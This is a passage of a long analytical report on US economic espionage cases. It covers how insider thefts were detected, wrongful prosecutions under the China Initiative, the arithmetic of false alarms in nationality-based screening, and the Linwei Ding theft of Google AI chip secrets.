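- Stressors: events that raise the risk, such as debt, divorce or a missed promotion.
- Concerning behaviours: things colleagues can see, such as threats, security violations or unexplained money.
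- Organisational response: what the employer does about them, which may be nothing, or something that makes the person angrier.
- The act itself, with whatever preparation it needs.

Bell fits the model fairly well because he had money troubles and a new friend, and his employer did not step in. Dongfan Chung fits it badly because he worked steadily for decades, and the court record attributes his conduct to a wish to help China, not to a crisis at home or a grievance at work. Ding and Xiaoqing Zheng, the GE turbine engineer, wanted to found companies, and ambition is hard to treat as a warning sign in an industry where employers look for it.

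The main evidence for the model is that experienced analysts recognise its descriptions of many past cases. It also directs attention to the employer's conduct. A manager who deals fairly with a grievance, or helps an employee through a debt, may prevent harm without surveillance.

But that evidence comes largely from studying people after they did harm. Divorce, debt and bad temper are common, and nearly everyone who experiences them stays honest, so finding them in a spy's history does little to show how well they predict spying. A better test would score a large group of employees in advance and count who later stole, but this is very hard because insider theft is rare and a company does not know how many thefts it has missed. The stages also do not always come in order, since a bad response from an employer may be what first upsets someone.

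If an analyst counts relatives in China as risky social contacts, the model becomes in effect a nationality test and will flag thousands of immigrants with ordinary families. The model seems more useful as a checklist for deciding how to help or question someone whose behaviour has already caused concern than for picking suspects.

### How the cases came to light

The public record shows reasonably clearly what the first lead was in ten of the cases described so far. The last column gives the time from the first known taking or approach to that lead.

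| Case | What first alerted anyone | How long it had gone on |
|---|---|---|
| Bell, Hughes Aircraft | A source or defector on the Polish side | More than two years |
| Hitachi, IBM | A consultant whom Hitachi asked for more documents | Unknown, but Hitachi already had some |
| Gaede, AMD and Intel | His own approach to the CIA | Years, by his account |
| Chung, Rockwell and Boeing | Papers found in another suspect's home | About two decades |
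| Jin, Motorola | A random customs check at the airport | Two days |
| Liew, DuPont | Information that reached DuPont in 2009, then an anonymous letter | More than ten years |
| Karabasevic, American Superconductor | The company's software running in a customer's turbine | About three months |
| Xiaoqing Zheng, GE | Encrypted files that GE noticed on his work computer | Several months |
| David Zheng, GE Aviation | An FBI inquiry into his trip to China | About eight months |
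| Ding, Google | New uploads that Google noticed in December 2023 | About a year and a half |

Only the Xiaoqing Zheng and Ding cases clearly began with a company's own monitoring. Both date from after 2011 and involved very large companies with money for security. Monitoring may have improved since then, but two cases are too few to establish that. Detection also came late in both cases, and Ding had copied more than 1,000 documents before Google noticed his new uploads.

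A consultant, a letter writer and someone on the Polish side provided three of the other eight leads by reporting what they knew. These cases support making it easy for employees, suppliers and former staff to report concerns. They also support treating staff well, because a person who distrusts the company is less likely to report a concern to it. At UMC, the IT department's discovery reached the wrong manager, who responded by approving laptops that the department could not monitor.

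Jin's case suggests that recording activity is easier than acting on the records in time. The court could later reconstruct in detail what she copied and when she came and went, but nobody at Motorola acted on that information during the two days when it would have helped.

The table covers well-known public cases, which biases it in at least three ways. It omits thefts that nobody discovered, and more careful people may have carried those out. It omits cases that companies dealt with privately. IBM confronted and dismissed three senior employees in 1982, and a company that catches someone through its logs today can do the same, so the table probably understates how often monitoring works. It may also exaggerate how long a typical theft lasts, because someone who takes papers for twenty years has many more chances to be caught than someone who copies a folder once.

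### Companies and the FBI

The FBI has an office that works with the private sector, and companies can call coordinators in its field offices. ODNI offers general advice in *Scenarios and Mitigations* (2024), a booklet that uses invented scenarios to show emerging-technology companies how foreign states, competitors and criminals may target them and how they can protect themselves.

Once a case begins, a company usually wants to cut off a suspect's access at once, while agents may want him to stay in place until they find out who is receiving the material. These aims were compatible in David Zheng's case because he had agreed to cooperate and GE knew about the investigation. His cooperation led agents to Yanjun Xu, the intelligence officer, whom GE could not have reached by dismissing Zheng.

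Information does not always flow so well, as the dispute over whether the FBI had warned Intel about Gaede showed. In November 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some executives complained that government help is often one-sided. They were complaining about military investigators, who say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, and not about the FBI. Still, any investigator faces the same difficulty, because a company can hand over its logs and personnel files, but an agent often cannot tell its managers what prompted his questions without revealing a secret source or harming an employee who may be innocent.

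There is also a dispute about whether the FBI still has enough people for this work. Former senior agents told The Independent that the bureau had become poorly equipped for counterintelligence after reassigning roughly a quarter of its agents to immigration cases, and up to 40 per cent in some big-city offices. The Intercept (2026) cites a lower figure from the immigration enforcement agency, which disclosed that 2,840 of 13,700 special agents, or about one in five, had been reassigned. In a CNN report carried by KTVZ, an Oregon television station, people familiar with the Justice Department's National Security Division said that many of its offices had lost at least half their staff and that senior FBI officials who oversaw counterintelligence had been forced out.

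The FBI rejects the conclusion. It would not discuss personnel numbers, but said it had a "robust counterintelligence operation" that "delivered record results in 2025". Representative Grace Meng called that statement inadequate in a March letter to the FBI's director, Kash Patel (Meng, 2026). Patel presents the changes as an improvement. *Patel says FBI has cut bureaucracy, moved 1,000 agents to field offices* (Sorace, 2026) describes a draft letter in which he told staff that the bureau had cut bureaucracy and moved agents closer to cases.

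The critics' figures are specific enough to take seriously, but several come from anonymous or former officials, and none show how many agents handle thefts from companies. An agent who spends part of his time on immigration may also still do other work. The FBI's "record results" are not much better as evidence, because espionage cases take years and an arrest in 2025 may reflect work from well before the reassignments. Any harm from the cuts would show first in leads that nobody followed up, which outsiders cannot count.

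The FBI went through something similar after the attacks of September 2001. Its director, Robert Mueller, moved resources to counterterrorism while the counterintelligence staff were still recovering from spy scandals and budget cuts, according to The Bulwark. The same article covers a current dispute in Washington over the FBI's role. One critic of the proposed changes warned of "a domestic spy agency with even less transparency", while a spokesperson for the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI would keep its power to run its own investigations.

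## The China Initiative and the cost of wrong accusations, 2013–2023

In the 2010s, FBI agents and prosecutors wrongly accused scientists of passing on secrets when the information was apparently not secret or the scientists had never shared it. People who worry about the FBI's staffing mostly fear the opposite mistake, that agents will miss thefts.

### Guoqing Cao and Shuyu Li

Cao and Li were scientists at Eli Lilly, a drug company in Indianapolis. Agents arrested them on 1 October 2013. Prosecutors alleged that they had sent Lilly's secrets about nine experimental drugs to Jiangsu Hengrui Medicine, a Chinese drug maker that Cao had joined. A Lilly executive valued the information at $55 million. That month a prosecutor told the court that the one word to sum up the indictment "would be 'traitor'", according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Feds drop case against former Lilly scientists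 accused of stealing secrets*.

The information concerned molecular targets, the molecules in the body that a drug is meant to act on. A company can keep secret which compound it is testing against a target, how it makes the compound and how well it works, but the target itself is often in the scientific literature. Fox Rothschild, the law firm that defended Cao, says it showed in a series of bail hearings that the targets in the case were publicly known. Prosecutors then obtained a new indictment that replaced the trade-secret charges with wire fraud, which does not require a trade secret. According to *Indiana Trade Secret Law*, the judge let the two men move from a supervised hostel to home detention.

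On 5 December 2014 prosecutors dropped the whole case "in the interests of justice", as AP reported in Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Charges Dropped Against Two Former Lilly Scientists* (2014). They said Lilly had recently given them "additional information" that changed the facts they had relied on. Lilly replied that it had only resubmitted part of what prosecutors already had. Cao's lawyer said the company had conceded that the material was not confidential. By then the defence had learned that a Lilly patent lawyer had changed his original statements, and that a former Lilly computer specialist no longer had the drive he had copied Cao's files onto.

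No court ruled on whether the information was secret. According to government filings, Li admitted on the day of his arrest that he had sent confidential material to Cao and tried to delete the emails, but the defence said he had admitted no wrongdoing. The defence's explanation of the mistake comes from an interested party, but it fits the order of events, because prosecutors dropped the trade-secret charges months before they dropped the rest of the case.

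Prosecutors in such cases depend heavily on the company that complains, because it knows the technology and supplies most of the documents. But the company also has a reason to call ordinary scientific knowledge a secret if that knowledge has gone to a competitor.

### Xiaoxing Xi

Xi came to the United States from China in 1989, became a citizen and chaired the physics department at Temple University in Philadelphia. He was no longer a foreign national when armed FBI agents arrested him at home on 21 May 2015.

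He was an expert on thin films of magnesium diboride, a superconductor. In 2006 he had leased a "pocket heater", a device for growing these films on flat surfaces. He had agreed with its owner, Superconductor Technologies, not to reproduce it or pass it on. Prosecutors accused him of breaking that agreement in four emails to colleagues in China. They charged him with four counts of wire fraud, for which he faced up to 80 years in prison, according to Conover (2015).

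The emails were about a different heater, a tubular one that Xi had invented himself. Physics World's *Chinese-American physicist cleared of spying allegations* (2015) reported that the blueprints prosecutors were using as evidence did not show the pocket heater. The indictment also called the pocket heater revolutionary, although details of its design had been public since a conference in 2003. Xi's lawyers gave prosecutors expert statements explaining the error, and the government moved to drop the charges on 11 September. Temple had meanwhile suspended him as chair and barred him from research and from contact with his graduate students.

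It is not clear how the mistake lasted so long. Xi alleges that the pocket heater's inventor told the lead FBI agent, Andrew Haugen, that the emails had nothing to do with the device, and that Haugen told prosecutors the opposite. Judge Cheryl Krause's opinion in *Xi v. Haugen* (2023) assumed this account was true, as the rules require at that stage of a case, but no court has tested it. Her court held that Xi could not sue Haugen personally, because judges should leave it to Congress to create such claims in national security matters. It revived his family's claims against the government because officials have no discretion to violate the Constitution.

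The lower court had found no clearly established right to have an expert check technical evidence before an arrest. Any specialist in thin films could have compared the emails with the device in an afternoon. In 2016, after this and other failures, the Justice Department required its local offices to work with national security prosecutors in Washington on cases of this kind. Those prosecutors had more experience with espionage but did not necessarily understand superconductors.

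### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018, the day the indictment of the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua became public. The initiative relied on existing criminal laws. Prosecutors were to give priority to trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage that benefited China, and to look at risks from foreign investment and supply chains. The plan also included a strategy on "non-traditional collectors", people such as university researchers who gather technology for a foreign state but are not intelligence officers.

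That last aim soon took up a large share of the work. Many professors had appointments, grants or places in talent programmes in China that they had not declared to their American universities or to the agencies that funded them. Prosecutors could charge an omission as a false statement, or as fraud if it had helped the professor to obtain a grant. These cases were much easier to build than trade-secret cases, because an investigator could compare a CV posted in China with a form filed in the United States and did not have to show that the professor had transferred any technology.

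The charges grew out of a reasonable concern. An agency that pays for a professor's time needs to know whether someone else is also paying for it, and a hidden foreign employer may want the results of the research. But universities had enforced their disclosure rules loosely for years and had often encouraged work with China. Some researchers left information out deliberately, while others had misread a form.

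#### Anming Hu

Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian citizen, researched nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville. He was the twelfth professor of Chinese origin or descent charged under the Initiative and the first to go to trial, according to CSET's *Professor acquittal*. Since 2011 Congress had barred NASA from using its funds for joint work with China. Prosecutors said that Hu had hidden a post at Beijing University of Technology to receive NASA grants.

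There was real evidence that Hu had omitted his Beijing post from documents he gave the University of Tennessee. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), a CV on his computer listed the post from September 2013, but the CV he gave the university when it hired him that November did not. His 2018 application for tenure also left it out. University officials testified that they would have expected him to disclose it. However, the university's form on outside interests mentioned payments for services above $10,000, so a professor with a smaller arrangement could easily have thought the form did not apply to him.

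The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu on all six charges. He concluded that Hu had been caught in a confusing set of rules, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021). Fraud requires an intent to deceive the victim, and Varlan wrote that "no rational jury" could find that Hu had a scheme to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. Axios' *Chinese researcher accused of spying under China Initiative acquitted of charges* (2021) reported that there was also no evidence that Hu had used a Chinese university's facilities, equipment or money for the NASA work.

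#### Why the department ended it

Other cases failed around the same time. In July 2021 prosecutors dropped charges against five visiting researchers whom they had accused of hiding links to the Chinese military on visa forms. In January 2022 they dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, after learning that the Energy Department had not required him to disclose the ties in question. In Kansas a jury convicted the chemist Feng Tao, but the trial judge threw out all but one of the convictions, and an appeals court reversed the remaining one in 2024.

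Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the Initiative on 23 February 2022. He said his review had found no sign that prosecutors had acted out of bias. But he said that grouping cases under one country's name had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China, and that universities had told him this was discouraging scientists from working in the United States. He also argued that the department needed a broader programme to deal with Russia, Iran and North Korea as well. The division would supervise academic cases more closely and consider whether to seek a civil or administrative penalty instead of prosecution.

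Olsen therefore ended the Initiative without admitting that its prosecutions had been unfair. This satisfied neither side, since critics wanted him to acknowledge profiling and supporters thought the department seemed to have given up a useful programme because of how it looked.

### What its defenders say

House Republicans call the Initiative a "vital tool" against Chinese theft of intellectual property. The convictions are the first evidence for their view. During the Initiative's three years, juries convicted the intelligence officer Yanjun Xu and Xiaorong You, a chemist who took trade secrets about drink-can coatings from Coca-Cola and another employer for a venture backed by the Chinese government. The disclosure cases were not all misunderstandings either. Charles Lieber, a US-born Harvard chemist, was convicted of lying to investigators about a Chinese talent programme that had paid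 him in cash.

They also point to the scale of Chinese collection. In 2020 FBI director Christopher Wray said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours. The Justice Department said that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state. The House Oversight Committee (2024) called China the greatest foreign threat to American security and accused the Biden administration of failing to confront it with urgency. A programme with a name and a budget can get local prosecutors to take on slow, technical cases they would otherwise avoid.

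The argument about scale is the stronger one. Several of the best-known convictions came from investigations that began before the Initiative did. Belgian police arrested Xu seven months before Sessions's announcement, and the GE turbine engineer Xiaoqing Zheng had also been arrested by then. Later counts are also hard to use, partly because they include cases that didn't involve technology. The Federalist's *Communist China's Spying Expanded Rapidly Across 20 States Under Biden and Harris* (2024) reports a House committee's tally of more than 55 espionage cases linked to the Chinese Communist Party between January 2021 and October 2024, but some of these concerned harassment of dissidents or obstruction of justice. The Initiative was also over for most of that period, so the tally shows both that the threat continued and that the Justice Department kept bringing cases without the Initiative.

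An investigation is not a proven theft, either. Cao, Li, Xi and Hu would all have appeared in a count of open cases.

### What the studies measured

Four studies supply most of the numbers in this dispute, and each counted something different.

Andrew Kim, a law professor, examined 136 cases against 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015. He inferred defendants' ethnicity from their names because court records do not give it. People with Chinese names made up 17 per cent of defendants before 2009 and 52 per cent from 2009 on. Of the defendants with Asian names, 21 per cent were never proved guilty of spying or another serious crime, compared with 11 per cent of those with Western names. These defendants were acquitted, had their charges dropped, or admitted only a minor offence, such as a false statement, and received probation. Among those convicted, defendants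 with Asian names got sentences about twice as long as those with Western names.

Names are an imperfect guide to ancestry, since someone named Lee may or may not be of Chinese descent, and the groups were small enough for a few cases to shift the percentages. An acquittal doesn't prove innocence. The rise after 2009 could reflect more theft for China, more attention to it, or both, and the study doesn't show which. The difference in failed cases is harder to explain by more theft. If prosecutors had required equally good evidence against everyone, their cases would probably have failed at similar rates, whichever group stole more. The difference suggests a lower threshold for charging the defendants whose cases failed more often, but it doesn't prove one, because cases with a foreign element may be harder to win.

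In 2021, MIT Technology Review built a database of China Initiative cases from court records and current and archived versions of the Justice Department's web page. It found 77 cases and more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Research integrity cases, which mostly involved undisclosed ties, rose from none in 2018 to 16 of the 31 new cases in 2020.

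The reporters had to decide for themselves which cases to include, because the Justice Department had never defined a China Initiative case and removed some from its web page after they asked questions. The low conviction figure also calls for caution, because many cases were still pending and some defendants were hackers in China who were unlikely to be tried in the United States. The finding that cases shifted towards research integrity is better supported, because it depends on the charges and not on how the cases ended.

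Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration, counted 1,485 people whom the authorities had identified as spies in the United States from 1990 to 2019. Of these, 890 were born abroad, 583 in the United States, and 12 were of unknown origin. In an average year, about one foreign-born resident in 1.2 million was identified as a spy, compared with one native-born American in 13.1 million.

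Either side can quote these figures, because the foreign-born rate is about eleven times the native-born rate but both are tiny. Both rates are of limited use for judging a company's engineers. Nowrasteh's count covers theft of government secrets as well as commercial ones, along with related crimes such as illegal exports, and Mexico ranks near the top among countries of birth. He divided by the whole population, including children and others with no access to secrets. "Foreign-born" also includes naturalised citizens, and the count omits spies who were never caught.

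In a 2023 study, Yu Xie and colleagues used the addresses on scientific papers to find researchers with Chinese names who had worked at American institutions and then moved abroad. About 900 left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, and the number rose faster after 2018. They also reported a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those surveyed, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country.

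Departures began rising long before the Initiative, while China was offering better salaries and laboratories and the number of Chinese scientists in the United States was growing. The pandemic also fell in the middle of the period in question. An address on a paper doesn't show why someone moved. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars helped run the survey, so worried people were probably more likely to answer. Zhang (2026), in *重启“中国行动计划”？*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, says that departures surged by 75 per cent after the Initiative began, which implies a much firmer causal link than the data support. Still, it would be surprising if the arrests had no effect. Such losses matter, as Qian Xuesen's departure did, because scientists who leave take skills that were never written down.

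### Why most alarms are false

None of these studies shows how a company should screen its own staff. The main difficulty is arithmetic, as an illustrative example shows.

Suppose five of a company's 10,000 employees are stealing secrets, and the company uses software that flags unusual behaviour. The software catches 80 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else, which would be very good for a real system. It flags four of the five thieves and about 200 of the other 9,995 employees. Only four of the roughly 204 people flagged, or about one in 51, are thieves.

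The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = s × p ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where *p* is the base rate, the proportion of employees who are thieves, *s* is the share of thieves that the screen catches and *f* is the share of honest people it wrongly flags. Here *p* is 0.0005, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.02, which gives just under 2 per cent. The result is so low because honest people outnumber thieves by 2,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them swamps the real cases.

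#### Adding nationality

Now suppose that 2,000 of the employees are nationals of a country whose government is known to collect technology. Whether nationality helps the company find the five thieves depends on how many of them are in this group, which the company does not know. If one is, the group steals at the same rate as everyone else. If three are, a member of the group is six times as likely to be a thief as a colleague outside it.

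The table compares four policies. The stricter screen catches 90 per cent of thieves but also flags 5 per cent of honest people. The figures are averages, so some of the counts are not whole numbers.

| Policy | Thieves caught if one is in the group | Thieves caught if three are in the group | Honest employees flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen for everyone | 4.0 | 4.0 | About 200 |
| Ordinary screen for the group only | 0.8 | 2.4 | About 40 |
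| Stricter screen for the group, ordinary screen for the rest | 4.1 | 4.3 | About 260 |
| Flag everyone in the group | 1 | 3 | About 2,000 |

Nationality carries some information if the group's rate of theft is higher. With three thieves in the group, an alarm about one of its members is correct about one time in 18, compared with one in 51. But a company that screens only the group ignores 8,000 people and catches fewer thieves than before. If it keeps screening everyone and applies the stricter screen to the group, it catches 0.3 more thieves on average and flags 60 more honest people, all of them in the group. That is 200 more honest people flagged for each additional thief caught, or 600 if the group's rate is no higher than everyone else's.

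Checking employees' conduct after an alarm can make suspicions much more accurate. Suppose someone compares each of the 204 alarms with the employee's actual assignments, and this clears 95 per cent of the honest people and, mistakenly, 10 per cent of the thieves. About ten honest people and 3.6 thieves remain under suspicion, so roughly one in four suspicions is right. These numbers are invented too. Such a check can help distinguish thieves from honest employees because it uses facts about each person, such as whether she needed the files, while nationality is the same for all 2,000 members of the group.

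The harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond to it. A manager who asks about a large download takes ten minutes of an employee's time. Xi's experience shows how much harm an arrest can do when nobody checks the explanation first.

#### What a company would need to know

To fill in the table with real numbers, a company would need the rate of theft in each group among people with comparable access. Nobody has those rates, because undetected thefts are missing from the records and the known ones reflect where investigators looked. If security staff watch Chinese engineers twice as closely as their colleagues, they will find a larger share of the thieves in that group, and the results will seem to justify the closer watch. Checking a random sample of employees in every group equally closely would help correct for this, but with five thieves in 10,000 employees, even a sample of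 1,000 would probably contain one or none.

The screen's error rates are just as uncertain. Like the critical-path model, the screen can in effect become a nationality test, for example if it treats trips to China as unusual. A company can measure this by comparing how often alarms about each group turn out to be wrong. Government agencies could publish the same comparison for investigations they close without charges. This would answer Olsen's question about a lower standard better than impressions of prosecutors' motives.

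### Attempts to revive the Initiative

Members of Congress have tried several times to bring the programme back. In September 2024 the House debated a bill to create a Justice Department "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party. Supporters said it would deter Chinese operations, while Representative Jerrold Nadler called it "simply a rehash" of the old programme, according to the Congressional Record (2024). The House passed the bill, but the Senate did not.

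The second attempt to revive the Initiative was made through the budget. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package with an accompanying report that directed the Justice Department to restore the Initiative's policies. Representative Tom Cole defended the instruction as necessary to counter China, according to Samson's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (2026). Chu and Hirono, Democratic members of the House and Senate, wrote to the committees' leaders to oppose it. Congress removed the language before the final vote in January 2026, according to *Community Victory* (2026) from the Asian American Scholar Forum (AASF). The next year's bill would give the National Security Division 3.2 per cent more money, and the House Appropriations Committee's summary of it, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations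 Bill*, does not mention the Initiative.

Representative Lance Gooden had meanwhile reintroduced the bill. The current text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026), would set up the CCP Initiative for six years, with its own resources, and keep it separate from work on other countries. Its priorities closely follow those of the 2018 China Initiative, including a strategy on researchers as "nontraditional collectors". According to WTFVote's *Protect America’s Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act*, the House Judiciary Committee approved the bill 14 to 9 in March 2026 and sent it to the full House on 15 June. The legislative tracker Legilist's *Protect America’s Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* records no vote by the full House. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before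 then.

Some lawyers say that the practice has returned without a law. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, told a panel in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0", according to *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026). He described a large increase in investigations of researchers with links to China, including home searches and border stops, but said that most had not led to charges. He also said that the government now relies more on civil suits and cancelled visas than on criminal cases. A defence lawyer sees many such investigations, but only those of his own clients, so figures are needed to check his account. If he is right about the methods, outsiders will find mistakes harder to spot than in Xi's or Hu's case, because a cancelled visa seldom leads to a trial where the government has to produce its evidence.

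The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard both concerns that month at a hearing on *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026). According to Legis1, one witness asked for tighter research security at universities and national laboratories, and another asked for a rule requiring investigations to rest on evidence, with safeguards against bias. Gooden's bill contains no such rule. It would require the Attorney General to report to Congress every year on ten subjects, including the Initiative's progress, its spending and the economic loss from Chinese theft, but not the number of people investigated and cleared, or charged and acquitted.

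## Cases involving AI chips, data centres and models, 2018–2026

In March 2024, two years after the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding with stealing trade secrets from Google. Judge Vince Chhabria let the case go to trial, but at a hearing in April 2025 he raised an old complaint about such prosecutions. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a country other than China.

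### What Ding took

Training a large AI model can take thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and software to divide the work among them. Google designs some of its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). It also buys graphics processing units (GPUs) from another company and puts them in machines it designs. Ding wrote software that helped the GPUs run efficiently, and Google let him read confidential documents about the rest of the system because of his job.

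In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories:

1. Instruction sets, protocols and internal specifications for the main components of the TPU chip.
2. The design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems.
3. The software that manages TPUs and divides work among them.
4. The design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines and systems.
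5. The software that lets GPUs communicate and divides work among them.
6. The design of a chip in Google's "SmartNIC", a network card that moves data quickly across large networks.
7. The networking software that runs on that card.

These documents describe the systems used to train and run AI models. The categories do not include model weights, so nobody could have run Google's Gemini model from them. To use the documents, a company would first have had to build the systems they describe. Some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

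Google had taken fairly elaborate precautions. It logged file transfers, restricted documents like these to staff who worked on the subject, and limited network access for employees travelling in China. Its security team got an alert if an employee's account logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another.

Ding got around some of Google's security measures. According to Law360, a Google security manager told the jury that pasting text into a notes application had removed the information identifying it as Google's. In December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this.

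### Two companies in China

Ding made his first upload on 21 May 2022. About three weeks later he began receiving emails from the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company developing software to speed up machine learning. Rongshu had offered him the job of chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for the company.

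By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. Zhisuan was accepted into MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, and agreed to give an affiliate of the incubator 7 per cent of its shares in return for capital. In November Ding presented the company to investors in Beijing. That week he circulated a document that mentioned Zhisuan's experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

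In December he prepared an application to a talent programme in Shanghai. He wrote that his product would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. In an internal memo that month, Zhisuan described plans to sell its services to government agencies and universities.

Google noticed new uploads that month. Ding told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. He resigned on 26 December. On 29 December, Google learned about his presentation in Beijing, cut off his access and searched his past network activity, which showed the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Google had held these records throughout the three weeks it relied on his signed statement.

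Google told the FBI within days, according to The Wire China. Agents searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

### The trial

At the trial in January 2026, prosecutors told the jury that Ding had acted out of greed and then offered Google's technology to China. They called an MIT computer science professor to show that the technology was secret and extremely valuable. An FBI agent testified that Ding had used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice president he had named as a reference.

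Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said in his closing argument that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, and told jurors that the government was "asking you to speculate", as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported. A technical expert for the defence testified that a competitor could not have replicated Google's system from the files and would have gained little from them.

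Even if Ding never used the files, he could still be convicted. Both crimes cover copying and possession, and Chhabria had ruled in 2025 that economic espionage does not require the defendant to disclose the secrets to anyone. But the lack of use made his intent harder to prove, because jurors had to infer what he planned to do with the files from what he told other people.

The expert's point about replication fits the Bucy report, but a document that isn't sufficient to replicate a technology can still be valuable, for example if it saves a competitor from repeating a failed design. Ding had also told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Founders often exaggerate to investors, so the claim is better evidence of his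 plans than of what the files made possible.

On 29 January the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI. The espionage convictions no longer stand, but descriptions of the case written before August 2026 often repeat the official's claim.

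Ding asked for an acquittal or a new trial, arguing in part that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Chhabria rejected that argument in June. Later that month he denied Ding a new trial, writing that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He postponed deciding whether Ding had also intended to benefit the Chinese government.

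### Why the judge threw out the espionage convictions

The charges covered copying between June 2022 and April 2023, but most of the evidence about the Chinese government came from later in 2023.

| Period | What Ding did with Google's files | His business plans |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to early May 2023 | Uploaded more than 1,000 to a personal account | A post at Rongshu, then forming Zhisuan |
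| September to November 2023 | No copying alleged | Sought work with state bodies and cited government AI policy in a presentation for investors |
| December 2023 | Uploaded more, and downloaded the earlier files to his own computer | Talent-programme application and the memo on selling to public bodies |

Prosecutors argued that Ding had planned from the beginning to make his company succeed by working with the Chinese state, so his later conduct was evidence of his earlier intent. They also relied on the download in December 2023, when his interest in state customers was well documented.

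At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria answered that the theft was complete by April and that prosecutors had never argued to the jury that the download was also a theft. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial with "a few sentences", Courthouse News reported.

On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft convictions. He wrote that no trial evidence indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. The evidence "merely suggested" that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

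Even with better timing, prosecutors would have had to prove the required intent. The NetLogic engineers Lee and Ge, and later Jin, had also avoided espionage convictions because prosecutors did not prove it.

But selling to a government is not always easy to separate from benefiting it, since a government that buys a computing service presumably gets something useful. Prosecutors presented evidence that Ding wanted to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips. If he knew when he copied the files that such customers would use Google's technology, he arguably knew that the theft would benefit them, even if he did it for money. In 2025 Chhabria himself had treated the memo on selling to public bodies as enough to let the espionage charges proceed. The dates therefore seem the stronger reason for the acquittal.

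Ding's lack of organisation may also have helped him. In the same order, Chhabria used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) noted in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government. It is hard to prove that someone who improvises had a settled plan a year earlier, though the same carelessness leaves plenty of evidence of theft.

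### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay just over $189,000 in restitution. Business Today (2026) reported a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported $2,500.

The prison term is far below the maximum of ten years for each theft count. Jin received four years after a similar acquittal.

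In October Ding was appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department was appealing to have the espionage convictions restored. Prosecutors usually cannot appeal an acquittal, but they can here because the jury had already convicted Ding. If they show that a reasonable jury could have found the necessary intent from the evidence, the appeals court can reinstate the verdict without another trial. Prosecutors could not appeal in Jin's case because she was tried without a jury and there was no guilty verdict to restore.

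### Sanctions after the acquittal

The State Department did not have to wait for the appeals before imposing its October sanctions. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law on 5 January 2023. The act covers foreign people and organisations that knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft poses a serious threat to US security, foreign policy or the economy. It applies whether or not a foreign government benefits.

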